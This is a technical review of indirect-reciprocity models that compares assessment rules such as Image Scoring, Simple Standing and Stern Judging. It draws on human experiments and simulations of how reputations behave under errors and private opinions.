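The remaining argument for Image Scoring is that it needs little information. Observers with private opinions are also less likely to disagree under it, since they can agree about the donor without agreeing about the recipient. Ulrich Berger's Tolerant Scoring, which Sigmund cites, keeps this advantage without blaming every refusal. It is a first-order rule under which cooperation can be stable. Observers sample two of an agent's past actions and tolerate a single refusal, so an agent that occasionally turns away a defector usually keeps its good reputation.

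These models also assume that agents cannot choose whom they meet, and Image Scoring works better when they can. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let agents donate to anyone in their group or to nobody. With random pairs, Image Scoring produced the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection. With partner choice, cooperation was almost complete. An agent that can pick its recipient does not have to damage its own reputation by refusing a defector, because it can help somebody else. The case against Image Scoring is therefore strongest where agents must answer the requests they receive, and weaker in a market where they choose their partners from a list.

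### How people judge justified refusals

Early experiments showed that people help those who have helped others, but not whether they excuse justified refusals. In one that Milinski describes, he and Claus Wedekind had eight groups of ten Swiss students decide whether to give each other money. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4, and donors could see the recipient's earlier decisions. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average score than those who got none. Donors could have produced this result by following either Image Scoring or a standing rule.

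Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to tell the two rules apart. They formed 23 groups of seven and secretly instructed one player in each group never to help. The other six eventually had to decide whether to give to this "NO-player", and most discriminators of either kind would refuse. The experiment tested how the rest of the group then treated those who had refused. They should have received no less help if the group used a standing rule, but less if it used Image Scoring.

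Over 16 rounds, the group refused players who had refused the NO-player almost as often as Image Scoring predicted and much more often than standing predicted. These players seemed to expect this, since they were more generous to everyone else, which would have been pointless if they had thought their refusals would be excused. In 12 of the groups, donors saw the recipient's past decisions and information about the players the recipient had chosen whether to help. In 11, they saw only the decisions. The extra information made no obvious difference, which Milinski thinks is probably because all the players had watched every earlier round. Milinski and colleagues suggest that standing may require too much working memory.

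*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews later experiments, which had more mixed results. Aljaž Ule and colleagues offered donors second-order information for a small fee. Among participants who helped conditionally, about twice as many relied on the recipient's actions alone as also used second-order information. Violet Swakman and colleagues found that people did use second-order information about refusals, and were more willing to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. In 2020, Hitoshi Yamamoto and colleagues found that people given written scenarios judged refusing a bad recipient to be neither good nor bad.

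Yamamoto's group followed this up with a larger study, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), which collected 1,850 responses through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant read one of 18 scenarios about two restaurant workers. Bob asks Alice to take his night shift so that he can go to a concert, and Alice, who has plenty of time, agrees or declines. The scenarios described each worker as well liked or badly thought of, or gave no description, which the researchers treated as a neutral reputation. Participants then rated how reliable, likeable and approachable Alice was.

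The ratings for the 18 scenarios fell into three clusters, which Yamamoto and colleagues interpreted as good, neutral and bad. They fit a simple pattern, in which a donor's reputation moves by one step at most:

| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing a good or neutral recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neutral | Good |
| Neutral | Good | Bad | Neutral |
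| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

Under this rule, refusing to help a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. The same refusal would hurt the donor under Image Scoring and make any donor good under Simple Standing and Stern Judging. The rule resembles Staying, except that helping a bad recipient still improves the donor's reputation. It also prevents the disguise described above, because a bad donor that refuses another bad agent stays bad.

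Yamamoto and colleagues then simulated a population that judges in this way, with b set to three times c. When 2% of intended help failed and new strategies entered at a rate of 2%, most agents came to help good and neutral recipients and refuse bad ones, and cooperation was almost complete. When 5% of intended help failed and new strategies entered less often, the population got stuck helping only neutral recipients, and cooperation stayed at about a third. The model left out assessment errors, so the first result may be too optimistic.

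Tateishi and Imada asked whether people pay more attention to the recipient's reputation when they judge members of their own group. They divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors in a giving game on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donor and the recipient could each belong to either group, the donor gave or refused, and the recipient had given in all five previous rounds or in none.

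Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They rated donors who gave to a good recipient only about 4 points higher than donors who gave to a bad one. For donors who gave, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by about 6 points more when both players belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. Tateishi and Imada found no such effect for donors who refused, so participants excused justified refusals to about the same extent in both groups. On the whole, participants rated justified refusals as neutral.

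These ratings are hard to reconcile with the 2001 experiment, where players who refused to help the NO-player lost help almost as if their refusals had been unjustified. The players in 2001 had to keep track of six others while making their own decisions. Tateishi and Imada's participants judged as outside observers, with the recipient's record in front of them, and had to answer questions about it correctly before giving a rating, so the record was difficult to overlook. Tateishi and Imada suspect that the lighter mental load explains the difference, but they didn't vary the load and say they have no firm basis for this explanation.

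Tateishi and Imada found a second conflict when they asked participants whether they would give to each donor if paired with them. The result for refusals was reversed. Participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, with odds about three times as high. No rule in this literature predicts that. The researchers suggest that Japanese participants may dislike extremely generous people, but say they have no clear explanation. The question was hypothetical and the analysis exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated with real money. For now, it is a reason not to assume that people act on the reputations they assign.

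Even taken at face value, a neutral verdict on justified refusals may not be lenient enough. If observers always approve of helping a defector, and a neutral verdict on refusing one amounts to an even chance of a good reputation, this is the same as the rule that excuses half of such refusals. The gap is then 0.5, and at b/c = 5 donors would do better to help defectors. The pattern in the restaurant study avoids this problem for good donors, who stay good whether they help a bad recipient or refuse, but neutral and bad donors can still improve their reputations by helping a defector.

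## Should helping a defector count against an agent?

Simple Standing and Stern Judging both excuse an agent that refuses to help a defector. They differ only in R(B, C), the reputation a donor gets for helping a defector, which is good under Simple Standing and bad under Stern Judging. When reputations are public, the stability condition doesn't show which rule is better. Both rules give the best possible reputation for refusing, so any value of R(B, C) from 0 to 1 meets the condition. Glynatsi and colleagues mark this entry as free.

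*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds a similar freedom in games where a whole group pays into a common pot. The norms that keep cooperation high and stable in these games share five entries, and the other seven can take any value, which gives 128 norms. These norms differ in how well they withstand free riders, and only the most robust stay stable when contributions bring a low return. Stable rules in the donation game can also differ in robustness, mainly because of what happens to agents that help everyone.

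### The danger of unconditional help

An unconditional helper does no direct harm, and among discriminators it rarely meets a bad recipient. Many such agents together are harmful because they also help free riders. Suppose again that b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates are 1%. Under Simple Standing, a lone free rider among discriminators earns only 0.14 for one turn as donor and one as recipient. If half of the agents help everyone, it earns 2.55. If all of them do, it earns 4.95 and the helpers earn 3.96. Free riders earn more than discriminators once fewer than about 21% of agents discriminate. Sasaki and colleagues show that this threshold is the same under all four basic rules in populations of discriminators and free riders. Stern Judging can therefore make a takeover by unconditional helpers less likely, but it is no better than Simple Standing at reversing one.

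Unconditional helpers can take over by drift, in which a strategy spreads by chance although it earns no more than the others. García and Traulsen describe the same process in direct reciprocity. Agents that copy their partner's last move earn the same as agents that always cooperate when the two interact, so their numbers change by chance. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors invade.

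When reputations are public, unconditional helpers earn slightly less than discriminators, and R(B, C) determines how much less. The table shows the difference in a population with only these two strategies.

| Share of discriminators | Loss from helping everyone, Simple Standing | Loss from helping everyone, Stern Judging | Bad agents under Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 0.019 | 0.114 | 2% |
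| 50% | 0.019 | 0.128 | 4% |
| 25% | 0.019 | 0.154 | 7% |

In the first row, the loss is almost six times as large under Stern Judging. Each time an unconditional helper helps a bad recipient, it loses c under Simple Standing, but c + b under Stern Judging, because it also gives up a good reputation. The ratio between the two is

(c + b) / c = 1 + b/c = 6.

Errors lower this to 5.85, because some help never arrives and observers misjudge some of the rest. Under rules between the two, observers approve of helping a defector with probability p, and each such act lowers the donor's payoff by c + (1 − p) × b on average. Blaming one act in ten raises this loss from 1 to 1.5, and blaming half of them raises it to 3.5.

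The lower rows show that the loss under Stern Judging grows as unconditional helpers spread. An agent that becomes bad by mistake is a recipient once, on average, before it next acts as donor and recovers. A discriminator refuses to help it and stays good, but an unconditional helper helps it and becomes bad too. If half of the agents help everyone, each bad agent makes an average of 0.5 others bad, so one mistake eventually produces an average of two bad agents instead of one. Unconditional helpers then meet more bad recipients and lose more.

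A loss of 0.019 does more to prevent drift in a larger population. Suppose one unconditional helper appears among 49 discriminators, and an agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the other earns. If both strategies earned the same, the newcomer's would have a 1 in 50 chance of taking over. With the losses in the table, the chance is about 1 in 84 under Simple Standing and less than 1 in 2,400 under Stern Judging. Among 500 agents, it falls to about 1 in 840,000 even under Simple Standing. These odds suggest that drift mainly threatens small communities, but the calculation assumes that agents know exactly what others earn and that only one newcomer appears at a time.

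Drift can be stronger when opinions are private. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) simulated populations of 50 agents, each with its own opinions. An unconditional helper took over a population of Simple Standing followers about as often as it would have if the two strategies had earned the same payoff.

### More strategies, same rule

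A population may also produce strategies that help only some defectors. *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) allowed for these by letting donors and observers consider the recipient's previous reputation as well as its current one, which gives 65,536 assessment rules and 256 donor strategies. For each rule, the paper simulated 50 agents with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%. The agents started with random strategies, usually copied others that earned more, and occasionally switched to a random one.

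Under Stern Judging, donors helped in more than 90% of encounters. Only about 0.2% of all the rules performed as well. Simple Standing had kept cooperation high when strategies could depend only on current reputations, but it didn't with the larger set of strategies. This is probably because the larger set includes many strategies that help some bad recipients, such as those that were good until recently, and Simple Standing puts agents that use these strategies at little disadvantage.

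Under all the successful rules, observers judged a donor by whether it helped a recipient that had been good in its last two assessments, and a good donor lost its good reputation if it helped one that had been bad in both. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern: L2, L5, L6 (Stern Judging) and L8. They are the four in which a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient.

Santos and colleagues also measured each rule's complexity by counting the conditions in the shortest logical formula for it. Under Simple Standing, which needs two conditions, the donor is good if it helped or if the recipient is bad. Under Stern Judging, which needs four, the donor is good if it helped and the recipient is good, or if it refused and the recipient is bad. Stern Judging was the simplest rule to exceed 90% cooperation, and more complicated rules did no better. The result held when strategies'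 payoffs were reduced in proportion to their complexity, and it didn't depend much on population size or b/c.

Every agent in these simulations used the same assessment rule throughout, and reputations were public, although individuals misread 1% of them. The simulations show what Stern Judging does for a population that already uses it, but they don't test whether agents would come to adopt it.

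### Groups with different rules

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between assessment rules using 64 tribes of 64 agents. Each tribe had one of the 256 rules up to the third order, and its members used any of 16 strategies. In each generation, every agent met every other member of its tribe once, and strategies that earned more left more copies. Occasionally two tribes fought, and the one with higher average earnings was more likely to win. The loser's rule then moved towards the winner's, one entry at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe replaced members of the losing one.

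Pacheco and colleagues did 500 runs for each value of b and recorded which entries had become nearly universal after 9,000 generations. Together, those entries formed the rule called Stern Judging. Several kinds of conflict led to the same rule, differing only in how quickly they did so. The researchers attribute the rule's success to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter offers exactly one good act and one bad act.

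But the conditions were favourable. Assessment and execution errors each had a probability of only 0.1%, and reputations spread through a tribe without further mistakes. Agents also couldn't choose their own rule, and Kessinger and colleagues object that a rule can benefit a whole group and still fail to spread if individuals decide which rule to follow.

In their own model, individuals choose which of two gossip groups to belong to. Each group has its own rule and its own shared opinion of everyone in both groups. All agents discriminate, play with members of both groups, and tend to move to the group that earns more. With error rates of 2%, one group usually absorbs the other once it is large enough. Stern Judging could win from a minority against each of the other three basic rules, except against Shunning when b was only 2. In that case, the growing Shunning group would have let free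 riders in.

When one group follows Stern Judging and an equally large group follows Simple Standing, the Stern Judging group earns more because its members receive more help and give less. Members of both groups consider about 96% of their own group good. The Simple Standing group considers 83% of the Stern Judging group good, but the Stern Judging group considers only 75% of the Simple Standing group good. Each agent meets both groups equally often, so a follower of Stern Judging has a good reputation with 89.5% of the donors it meets and tries to help 85.5% of recipients. For a follower of Simple Standing, these percentages are reversed. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% of help failing to arrive, a follower of Stern Judging earns 3.55 and a follower of Simple Standing earns 3.31.

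The model has no unconditional helpers, so they play no part in this result. Stern Judging wins here because its followers give less help to outsiders than they get. That doesn't show that a population is better off with it, because the two groups cooperate internally to the same extent. Stern Judging needs a sizeable minority of followers to win, since a handful would lose to an established Simple Standing group. Its advantage also depends on agreement within groups. When Kessinger and colleagues gave every agent its own opinions, Stern Judging did badly and Simple Standing beat the other basic rules.

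### Reasons for leniency

An agent may help a defector because it doesn't know that the recipient is one. Under Stern Judging it still gets a bad reputation, because observers see only what it did. This is a minor problem when reputations are public. Suppose donors misread one reputation in five, observers read them all correctly, and the other error rates stay at 1%. In a population of discriminators, about 79% of agents are then good under Stern Judging and 82% under Simple Standing. Both figures are low mainly because donors refuse good recipients by mistake, which earns a bad reputation under either rule. Mistaken help to bad recipients lowers the Stern Judging figure only a little more, because few recipients are bad.

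A donor may also know the recipient's record but disagree with the observer about it. This objection is more serious because, under Stern Judging, a disagreement about the recipient leads to another about the donor. A rule that approves of all help prevents this second disagreement whenever the donor helps.

Murase and Hilbe find that this can reverse the outcome of competition between groups. They compared all 2,080 distinct norms up to the third order in a population of many groups. Agents had private opinions, played only within their own group and sometimes copied a strategy from another group. Cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of conditions, and the most successful norm was L1, under which helping is always good. Free riders survived in a few groups, which kept unconditional helpers from taking over the population. Murase and Hilbe attribute the contrast with Kessinger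 and colleagues' results to the shared opinions within the gossip groups in that study.

People, too, seem to approve of helping defectors. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments with 200 Japanese participants each. Participants read about a donor who helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation, and rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15. The table gives the median ratings.

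| Scenario | Help good | Refuse good | Help bad | Refuse bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a colleague's night shift | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Giving a neighbour personal advice | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Donating in an economic game | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

Adult participants rated helping a bad recipient almost as highly as helping a good one, which is close to Simple Standing and far from Stern Judging. There is also some evidence for sternness, as Santos and colleagues cite experiments in which infants preferred individuals who had harmed someone who hindered others. Neither kind of study shows which rule would sustain cooperation, and the adults were judging a single act whose consequences they would never see.

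### Giving a defector a way back

Receiving help in the donation game doesn't change an agent's reputation, so an agent with a bad reputation has to recover through what it does when it is next the donor. This weakens another argument for leniency, that a defector may need someone's help before it can return to cooperation.

The table shows how easily it can do this if all other agents discriminate and both error rates are 1%. The last column is the average number of times a bad agent asks for help in vain before recovering, assuming it discriminates too.

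| Rule | What makes a bad agent good | Chance per turn as donor if it discriminates | Chance per turn as donor if it helps everyone | Refusals before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | Helping anyone, or refusing a bad recipient | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Stern Judging | Helping a good recipient, or refusing a bad one | 98% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Image Scoring | Helping anyone | 34% | 98% | 3.0 |
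| Shunning | Helping a good recipient | 34% | 34% | 3.0 |

Stern Judging is therefore about as forgiving as Simple Standing towards an agent trying to recover. Pacheco and colleagues count this among its strengths, since an agent can always regain a good reputation with a single act. But a bad agent that helps another bad agent stays bad under Stern Judging, whereas it becomes good under Simple Standing. This makes little difference when bad agents are rare, but it could matter to newcomers that all start with bad reputations and mostly deal with each other.

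The models also assume that a bad agent is always able to help. A software agent that has run out of computing time may be unable to help others until another agent lends it some. Under Stern Judging, the lender would then get a bad reputation for making the agent's recovery possible. This case is a better argument for leniency than the general appeal to second chances.

### Blaming every dealing with a defector

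Shunning is stricter still, because it blames a donor that meets a bad recipient whether the donor helps or refuses. Since the blame is the same either way, Shunning is no better than Simple Standing at deterring donors from helping defectors.

Blaming agents for helping a bad agent spreads bad reputations. Under Stern Judging, a donor paired with a bad agent becomes bad only if it helps, so it can stop the spread by refusing to help. Under Shunning, the donor becomes bad whether or not it helps, which is why only about a third of agents end up good. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Shunning generally cannot keep cooperation above 50% even with public reputations.

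Outsiders make this worse. When Kessinger and colleagues paired a Shunning group with an equally large group that used Stern Judging, the Shunning group considered only about 7% of the other group good. Its members therefore often met recipients their own group considered bad, and lost their good reputations as a result. The Shunning group ended up considering only about 10% of its own members good, even though all of them were discriminators.

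## What private and mistaken judgements do to each rule

When observers form their own opinions, those who disagree about a recipient can also come to disagree about the donor. Under Stern Judging, which did well with public reputations, these disagreements spread until an agent's reputation is no more informative than a coin toss. Simple Standing does much better, but published models give conflicting results on whether it can keep out other strategies.

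### How one mistake spreads

Suppose that everybody discriminates, sees every encounter, and starts with a good opinion of everybody. T then helps somebody, and an observer, U, mistakenly marks T as bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

1. V meets T and helps. The others see help for a good agent and still think V good. U sees help for a bad agent. Under Simple Standing and Image Scoring, U approves anyway. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, U now thinks V bad as well.
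2. U meets T and refuses. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, U considers this a justified refusal. The others think T good, so under any of the four rules they now think U bad.
3. W meets U and refuses. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the others approve, since they think U bad. U still thinks well of itself, so it sees an unjustified refusal and thinks W bad.

Under Stern Judging, U now has a bad opinion of T, V and W, and everyone else has a bad opinion of U. This happened even though all of them followed the same rule and only one judgement was wrong.

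The disagreement can also end. Under Simple Standing, U changes its mind about T as soon as T helps anyone. Under Stern Judging, U changes its mind only if it also thinks well of the agent that T helps, and it may form bad opinions of others in the meantime. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) calculates how long a population takes to recover from a single disagreement if no more errors occur. Its formulas imply that 50 agents need about 50 encounters under Simple Standing, enough for each to act as donor once on average. Under Stern Judging they need about 175, and they have a 1 in 50 chance of never recovering. In that case, U ends up thinking everyone else is bad, and everyone else thinks U is bad.

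In practice, new errors occur long before the population has recovered from the last one. If 50 observers watch every encounter and each misjudges 1% of them, they make one mistake every two encounters on average.

### If opinions were independent

In a simple model of a population of discriminators, let p be the share of opinions that are good, and suppose that agents' opinions of a recipient are independent of one another. The donor then helps with probability p, and an observer thinks well of the recipient with probability p, whatever the donor thinks.

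Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of the donor in two cases. Either the donor helps and the observer thinks the recipient good, or the donor refuses and the observer thinks the recipient bad. In a steady state,

p = p² + (1 − p)²,

which has two solutions, p = 1 and p = 1/2. The first is unstable. If p slips to 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.9802, so the share of bad opinions roughly doubles each time the agents have all acted as donor. If everyone starts with a good reputation and observers misjudge 1% of acts, p falls to 86% after an average of three turns as donor, 63% after five and 50% after ten. At 1/2 it stays put.

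The doubling comes from the first two steps of the example. Before T next acts as donor, it is a recipient once on average. The donor is almost certainly somebody other than U, so it helps T, and U forms one new bad opinion. In a large population the donor is rarely U itself, but when it is, nearly everyone forms a bad opinion of U, so this adds a second new bad opinion on average.

Simple Standing removes the first of these effects, because U approves of all help. An observer disapproves only if the donor refuses a recipient that the observer thinks good, so

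p = 1 − p × (1 − p),

and the only solution is p = 1. But each bad opinion still leads to about one other, so errors accumulate. They stop accumulating only when bad opinions are common enough that observers often happen to share the donor's bad opinion of the recipient and excuse the refusal. If μ is again the probability of an assessment error, p settles at about 1 − √μ. With 1% errors this is 90%, and solving the equation exactly gives 91%. Because of the square root, making errors a hundred times rarer reduces the share of bad opinions only tenfold.

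Under Shunning, an observer approves only if the donor helps and the observer thinks the recipient is good, so the share of good opinions, p, satisfies p = p². Any share below 1 shrinks towards zero, and with 1% errors only about 1% of opinions are good.

Under Image Scoring the equation is p = p, so without errors any share of good opinions can persist. Assessment errors slowly pull that share to 1/2. Private reputations are no worse than public ones here, since observers never consult the recipient's reputation. Donors still have a reason to help defectors, however.

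The table compares the share of good opinions among discriminators under three assumptions, with 1% assessment errors and no execution errors. (The 34% given earlier for Image Scoring and Shunning also included help that failed to arrive.)

| Assessment rule | Public reputations | Private, independent opinions | Private, everyone sees every act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 99% | 50% | 50% |
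| Simple Standing | 99% | 91% | 98% |
| Shunning | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Image Scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### When observers watch the same act

Observers often watch the same act and reach the same verdict, which the independence assumption leaves out. For example, when U refuses T, nearly everyone condemns U at once.

If everyone thinks agent U is bad, that opinion does little further damage, because under Simple Standing or Stern Judging the next donor can refuse U and stay good. The opinion is more dangerous when only one agent holds it, because everyone else sees that agent's refusal to help U as defection. The independent model assigns bad opinions to agents at random, so it produces too many that only one agent holds.

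Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, modelled a population in which every agent observes every act. They tracked each agent's "goodness", the share of the population that thinks it good. A donor's new goodness depends on what it did and on the recipient's goodness. Under Simple Standing, a donor that helps gets a goodness of 1 − μ whoever the recipient is. If it refuses, only those who think the recipient bad approve of it, so refusing a popular recipient makes the donor unpopular. They applied this update to the whole distribution of goodness until it stopped changing, and the result closely matched their simulations.

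With 1% errors, Simple Standing produces three main groups:

- About 98% of agents have a goodness of 99%. They last acted by helping somebody.
- About 1% have a goodness of 2%. Like U, they refused somebody whom almost everyone else thought good.
- About 1% have a goodness of 97%. They refused an agent like U, and nearly everyone approved.

The average is 98%, or 1 − 2μ when errors are rare. One μ comes from the errors and the other from agents like U. The independent model gives 91% because it does not account for how rarely the disagreement goes further.

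Stern Judging gains no such benefit in the long run. If 60% of observers think the recipient good, about 60% will approve of a donor that helps and about 40% of one that refuses. Observers are therefore at least as divided about the donor as they were about the recipient, and each new error divides them slightly more. Eventually every agent has a goodness of about 1/2, however small the error rate. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki note that Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki had already derived the average of 1/2.

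Shared observation slows the decline. With a 1% error rate and everyone starting with a good reputation, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equation gives an average goodness of about 84% after ten turns as donor and 57% after fifty, whereas the independent model falls to 50% after ten. Stern Judging could therefore seem to work in a short trial with many observers even though it was slowly failing.

Average goodness under Image Scoring is also 1/2, because half of the agents last helped and have a goodness of 99%, while the other half last refused and have a goodness of 1%. Observers therefore agree almost completely about who is good, whereas under Stern Judging any two of them agree only half the time.

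### Why discriminating depends on agreement

Whether a rule can keep out other strategies depends on what discriminators earn compared with agents that always help or always refuse. The table shows each strategy's average payoff for one turn as donor and one as recipient when the rest of the population discriminates, again with b = 5, c = 1 and 1% assessment errors.

| Strategy | Stern Judging | Simple Standing, independent opinions | Simple Standing, everyone sees every act |
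|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminate | 2.00 | 3.63 | 3.92 |
| Always help | 1.50 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Always refuse | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Under Stern Judging, observers think well of everyone half the time, so all three strategies get the same amount of help. Free riders do best because they give none. Making help more beneficial doesn't change this, since free riders and discriminators gain equally.

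Under Simple Standing, free riders, which always refuse to help, do badly, but agents that always help do better than discriminators. When opinions are independent, either always helping or always refusing does at least as well as discriminating under any second-order rule. A discriminator's opinion of the recipient is then unrelated to the observers' opinions, so its choices look random to them. Its payoff is therefore a weighted average of the payoffs from always helping and always refusing, and can't exceed both. Discriminating can do better than both only if donors and observers tend to agree about whom to refuse.

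This helps to explain a discouraging result in Perret, Krellner and Han's *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*. They modelled an infinitely large population in which only a few agents observe each act, so opinions are effectively independent. They tested 258 strategies against each other, including always helping, always refusing, and discriminating under different assessment rules up to the third order.

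Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies, including Simple Standing, were stable whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. All 15 let a good donor stay good when it helps a bad recipient, which keeps disagreements about the recipient from damaging cooperators' reputations. Under seven of the 15, free riders had a good reputation half the time, and b had to be at least 2c to make up for this.

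With errors, none of the 15 remained stable, and the only stable strategy was to always refuse. The contrast with the error-free case arises partly because Perret and colleagues count a strategy as stable if invaders earn no more than its followers. Without errors, everyone eventually thinks well of everyone, so discriminators always help and earn exactly as much as unconditional helpers. This tie is enough to make discriminators stable, but errors break it.

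### How much observers agree

Agents' opinions are independent when few of them see each act and closely connected when all of them do, and most communities lie somewhere between. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 100 agents under 171 strategies. They varied the probability that an agent observes an encounter between 25% and 100%, and also tried a single observer per encounter.

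The study compared how often two agents agreed about a third with how often they would agree by chance. If 60% of opinions are good, two agents would agree by chance 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). They would always agree if everyone thought well of the same 60% of agents and badly of the rest.

When everyone observed every encounter, agreement was at least 5 percentage points above chance in about a quarter of the cases with discriminating strategies. In some cases agents agreed almost completely, even though only half of their opinions were good. Agreement fell as agents observed less, but some strategies still clearly exceeded chance when agents saw only a quarter of encounters. With a single observer, agreement was almost exactly at chance level. The published version, *We both think you did wrong* (2026), concludes that agreement exceeds chance at all but the smallest observation rates.

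Krellner and Han attribute the extra agreement to luck in whom a donor meets. A discriminator helps recipients it likes and refuses those it dislikes, so two discriminators can end up with very different reputations. The more observers see each act, the more of them share the resulting opinion. Agents that always help or always refuse don't split into groups with different reputations, so opinions about them agree only as much as chance predicts.

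In some of Krellner and Han's cases, a model that treated opinions as independent was off by nearly 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in its estimate of the share of good opinions. They conclude that findings about which strategies succeed with a single observer can't yet be applied to communities where many agents watch. By the same reasoning, a stability result that assumes everyone observes every encounter may not hold where most encounters have few witnesses. Under public assessment, by contrast, Kim and Murase found that unseen actions affect neither cooperation nor stability.

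### When Simple Standing is stable

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* also assumes that everyone observes every encounter, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Perret and colleagues. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let small groups of agents with each of the 16 second-order assessment rules invade a population using another. Every agent helped only those it judged good by its own rule. An agent whose rule approves of everyone therefore helps nearly everyone, and one whose rule condemns everyone is nearly a free rider.

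Only three rules were ever stable against all the others, and Stern Judging was not among them. Condemning everybody was always stable. Shunning was stable only within a narrow range, with a cooperation rate of about μ. Simple Standing was the third, with a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2μ when errors are rare. With 10% errors, it was stable when b was three times c, but agents using Image Scoring could invade when b was only 1.1 times c, and agents that approve of everyone could invade when b was 20 times c. The stable range was wider when errors were rarer.

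This result differs from the payoff table, where unconditional helpers earn more than followers of Simple Standing at b/c = 5, because the two use different kinds of unconditional helper. In this model, an agent that approves of everyone still makes assessment errors. It occasionally marks a recipient as bad and refuses to help, and observers condemn the refusal. With 1% errors, it earns about 3.91, just below the 3.92 that followers of Simple Standing earn. An agent that helps everyone without forming opinions avoids these refusals and earns 3.95.

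Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, considered invaders of this second kind, and the stable range shrank sharply. As assessment errors become rare, and if help never fails to arrive, Simple Standing resists both unconditional helpers and free riders only if

1 < b/c < 2.

The upper limit follows from the two kinds of refusal a follower makes. A follower refuses to help about 2μ of recipients. Half of these are agents like U that everyone considers bad, and refusing them does not harm its reputation. It alone has misjudged the other half, and observers condemn it for refusing them. An unconditional helper therefore gains μ × b by receiving help in a further μ of encounters, and loses 2μ × c by giving help in a further 2μ. It does better than a follower whenever b is more than 2c.

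For software agents, the narrower range seems safer to rely on. A program that accepts every request avoids errors in reputation records because it doesn't need any. The advantage is only 0.03 per pair of turns at b/c = 5 with 1% errors, though, so unconditional helpers would spread slowly.

### The leading eight with private opinions

The same paper sorts the leading eight into three types, depending on what happens to donors that help a bad recipient.

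Under L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4 and L7 (Staying), a good donor keeps its good reputation when it helps a bad recipient, which limits the spread of disagreements. Agents almost always cooperate when errors are rare, but the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) range of 1 to 2 applies to all four rules.

Under L2 (Consistent Standing) and L5, a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient, so disagreements spread further, and cooperation reaches only about 80% even with few errors. The spread is limited because a bad donor becomes good again by helping anyone. However, these norms also give unconditional helpers worse reputations, which makes the norms stable over a wider range of b/c.

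Under L6 (Stern Judging) and L8 (Judging), no donor can earn a good reputation by helping a bad recipient, and at most half of encounters end in help. Free riders can always invade Stern Judging, and they can invade Judging unless b is more than about five to ten times c, depending on the error rate.

Four of the six norms that can sustain substantial cooperation approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient. The other two, L2 and L5, approve of helping a bad recipient only when the donor is also bad. Perret and colleagues' 15 strategies all approve when the donor is good, but they had to pass a different test, which was to be stable without errors and with independent opinions.

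Hilbe and colleagues had earlier simulated 50 agents, with b = 5 and c = 1, to find which of the leading eight would prevail in the long run. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an encounter, and everyone who learned of the donor's action had a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or vice versa. For each norm in turn, agents could follow the norm, always help or always refuse. They mostly imitated agents that earned more and very occasionally tried a strategy at random.

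The table's last column shows how much of the time agents followed the norm. The two columns before it show how often the norm's followers thought well of each other and of free riders in a separate simulation, which had 30 followers, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 free riders.

| Norm | Good opinions of other followers | Good opinions of free riders | Time spent following the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
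| L1 | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (Judging) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The 50% figure for Judging is misleading. Agents that follow this rule come to think everyone is bad, so they never help and behave exactly like free riders.

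Simple Standing's failure is more surprising, since its followers thought better of each other than followers of any other norm did. A single unconditional helper had about a 10% chance of taking over a population of Simple Standing followers, five times what it would have if the two strategies earned the same. Free riders then easily replaced the unconditional helpers. After that, the population was unlikely to return to Simple Standing, because under L3 to L6 free riders gain good reputations by refusing to help each other, which is easy once they are common. A lone follower of the norm had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over a population of free riders.

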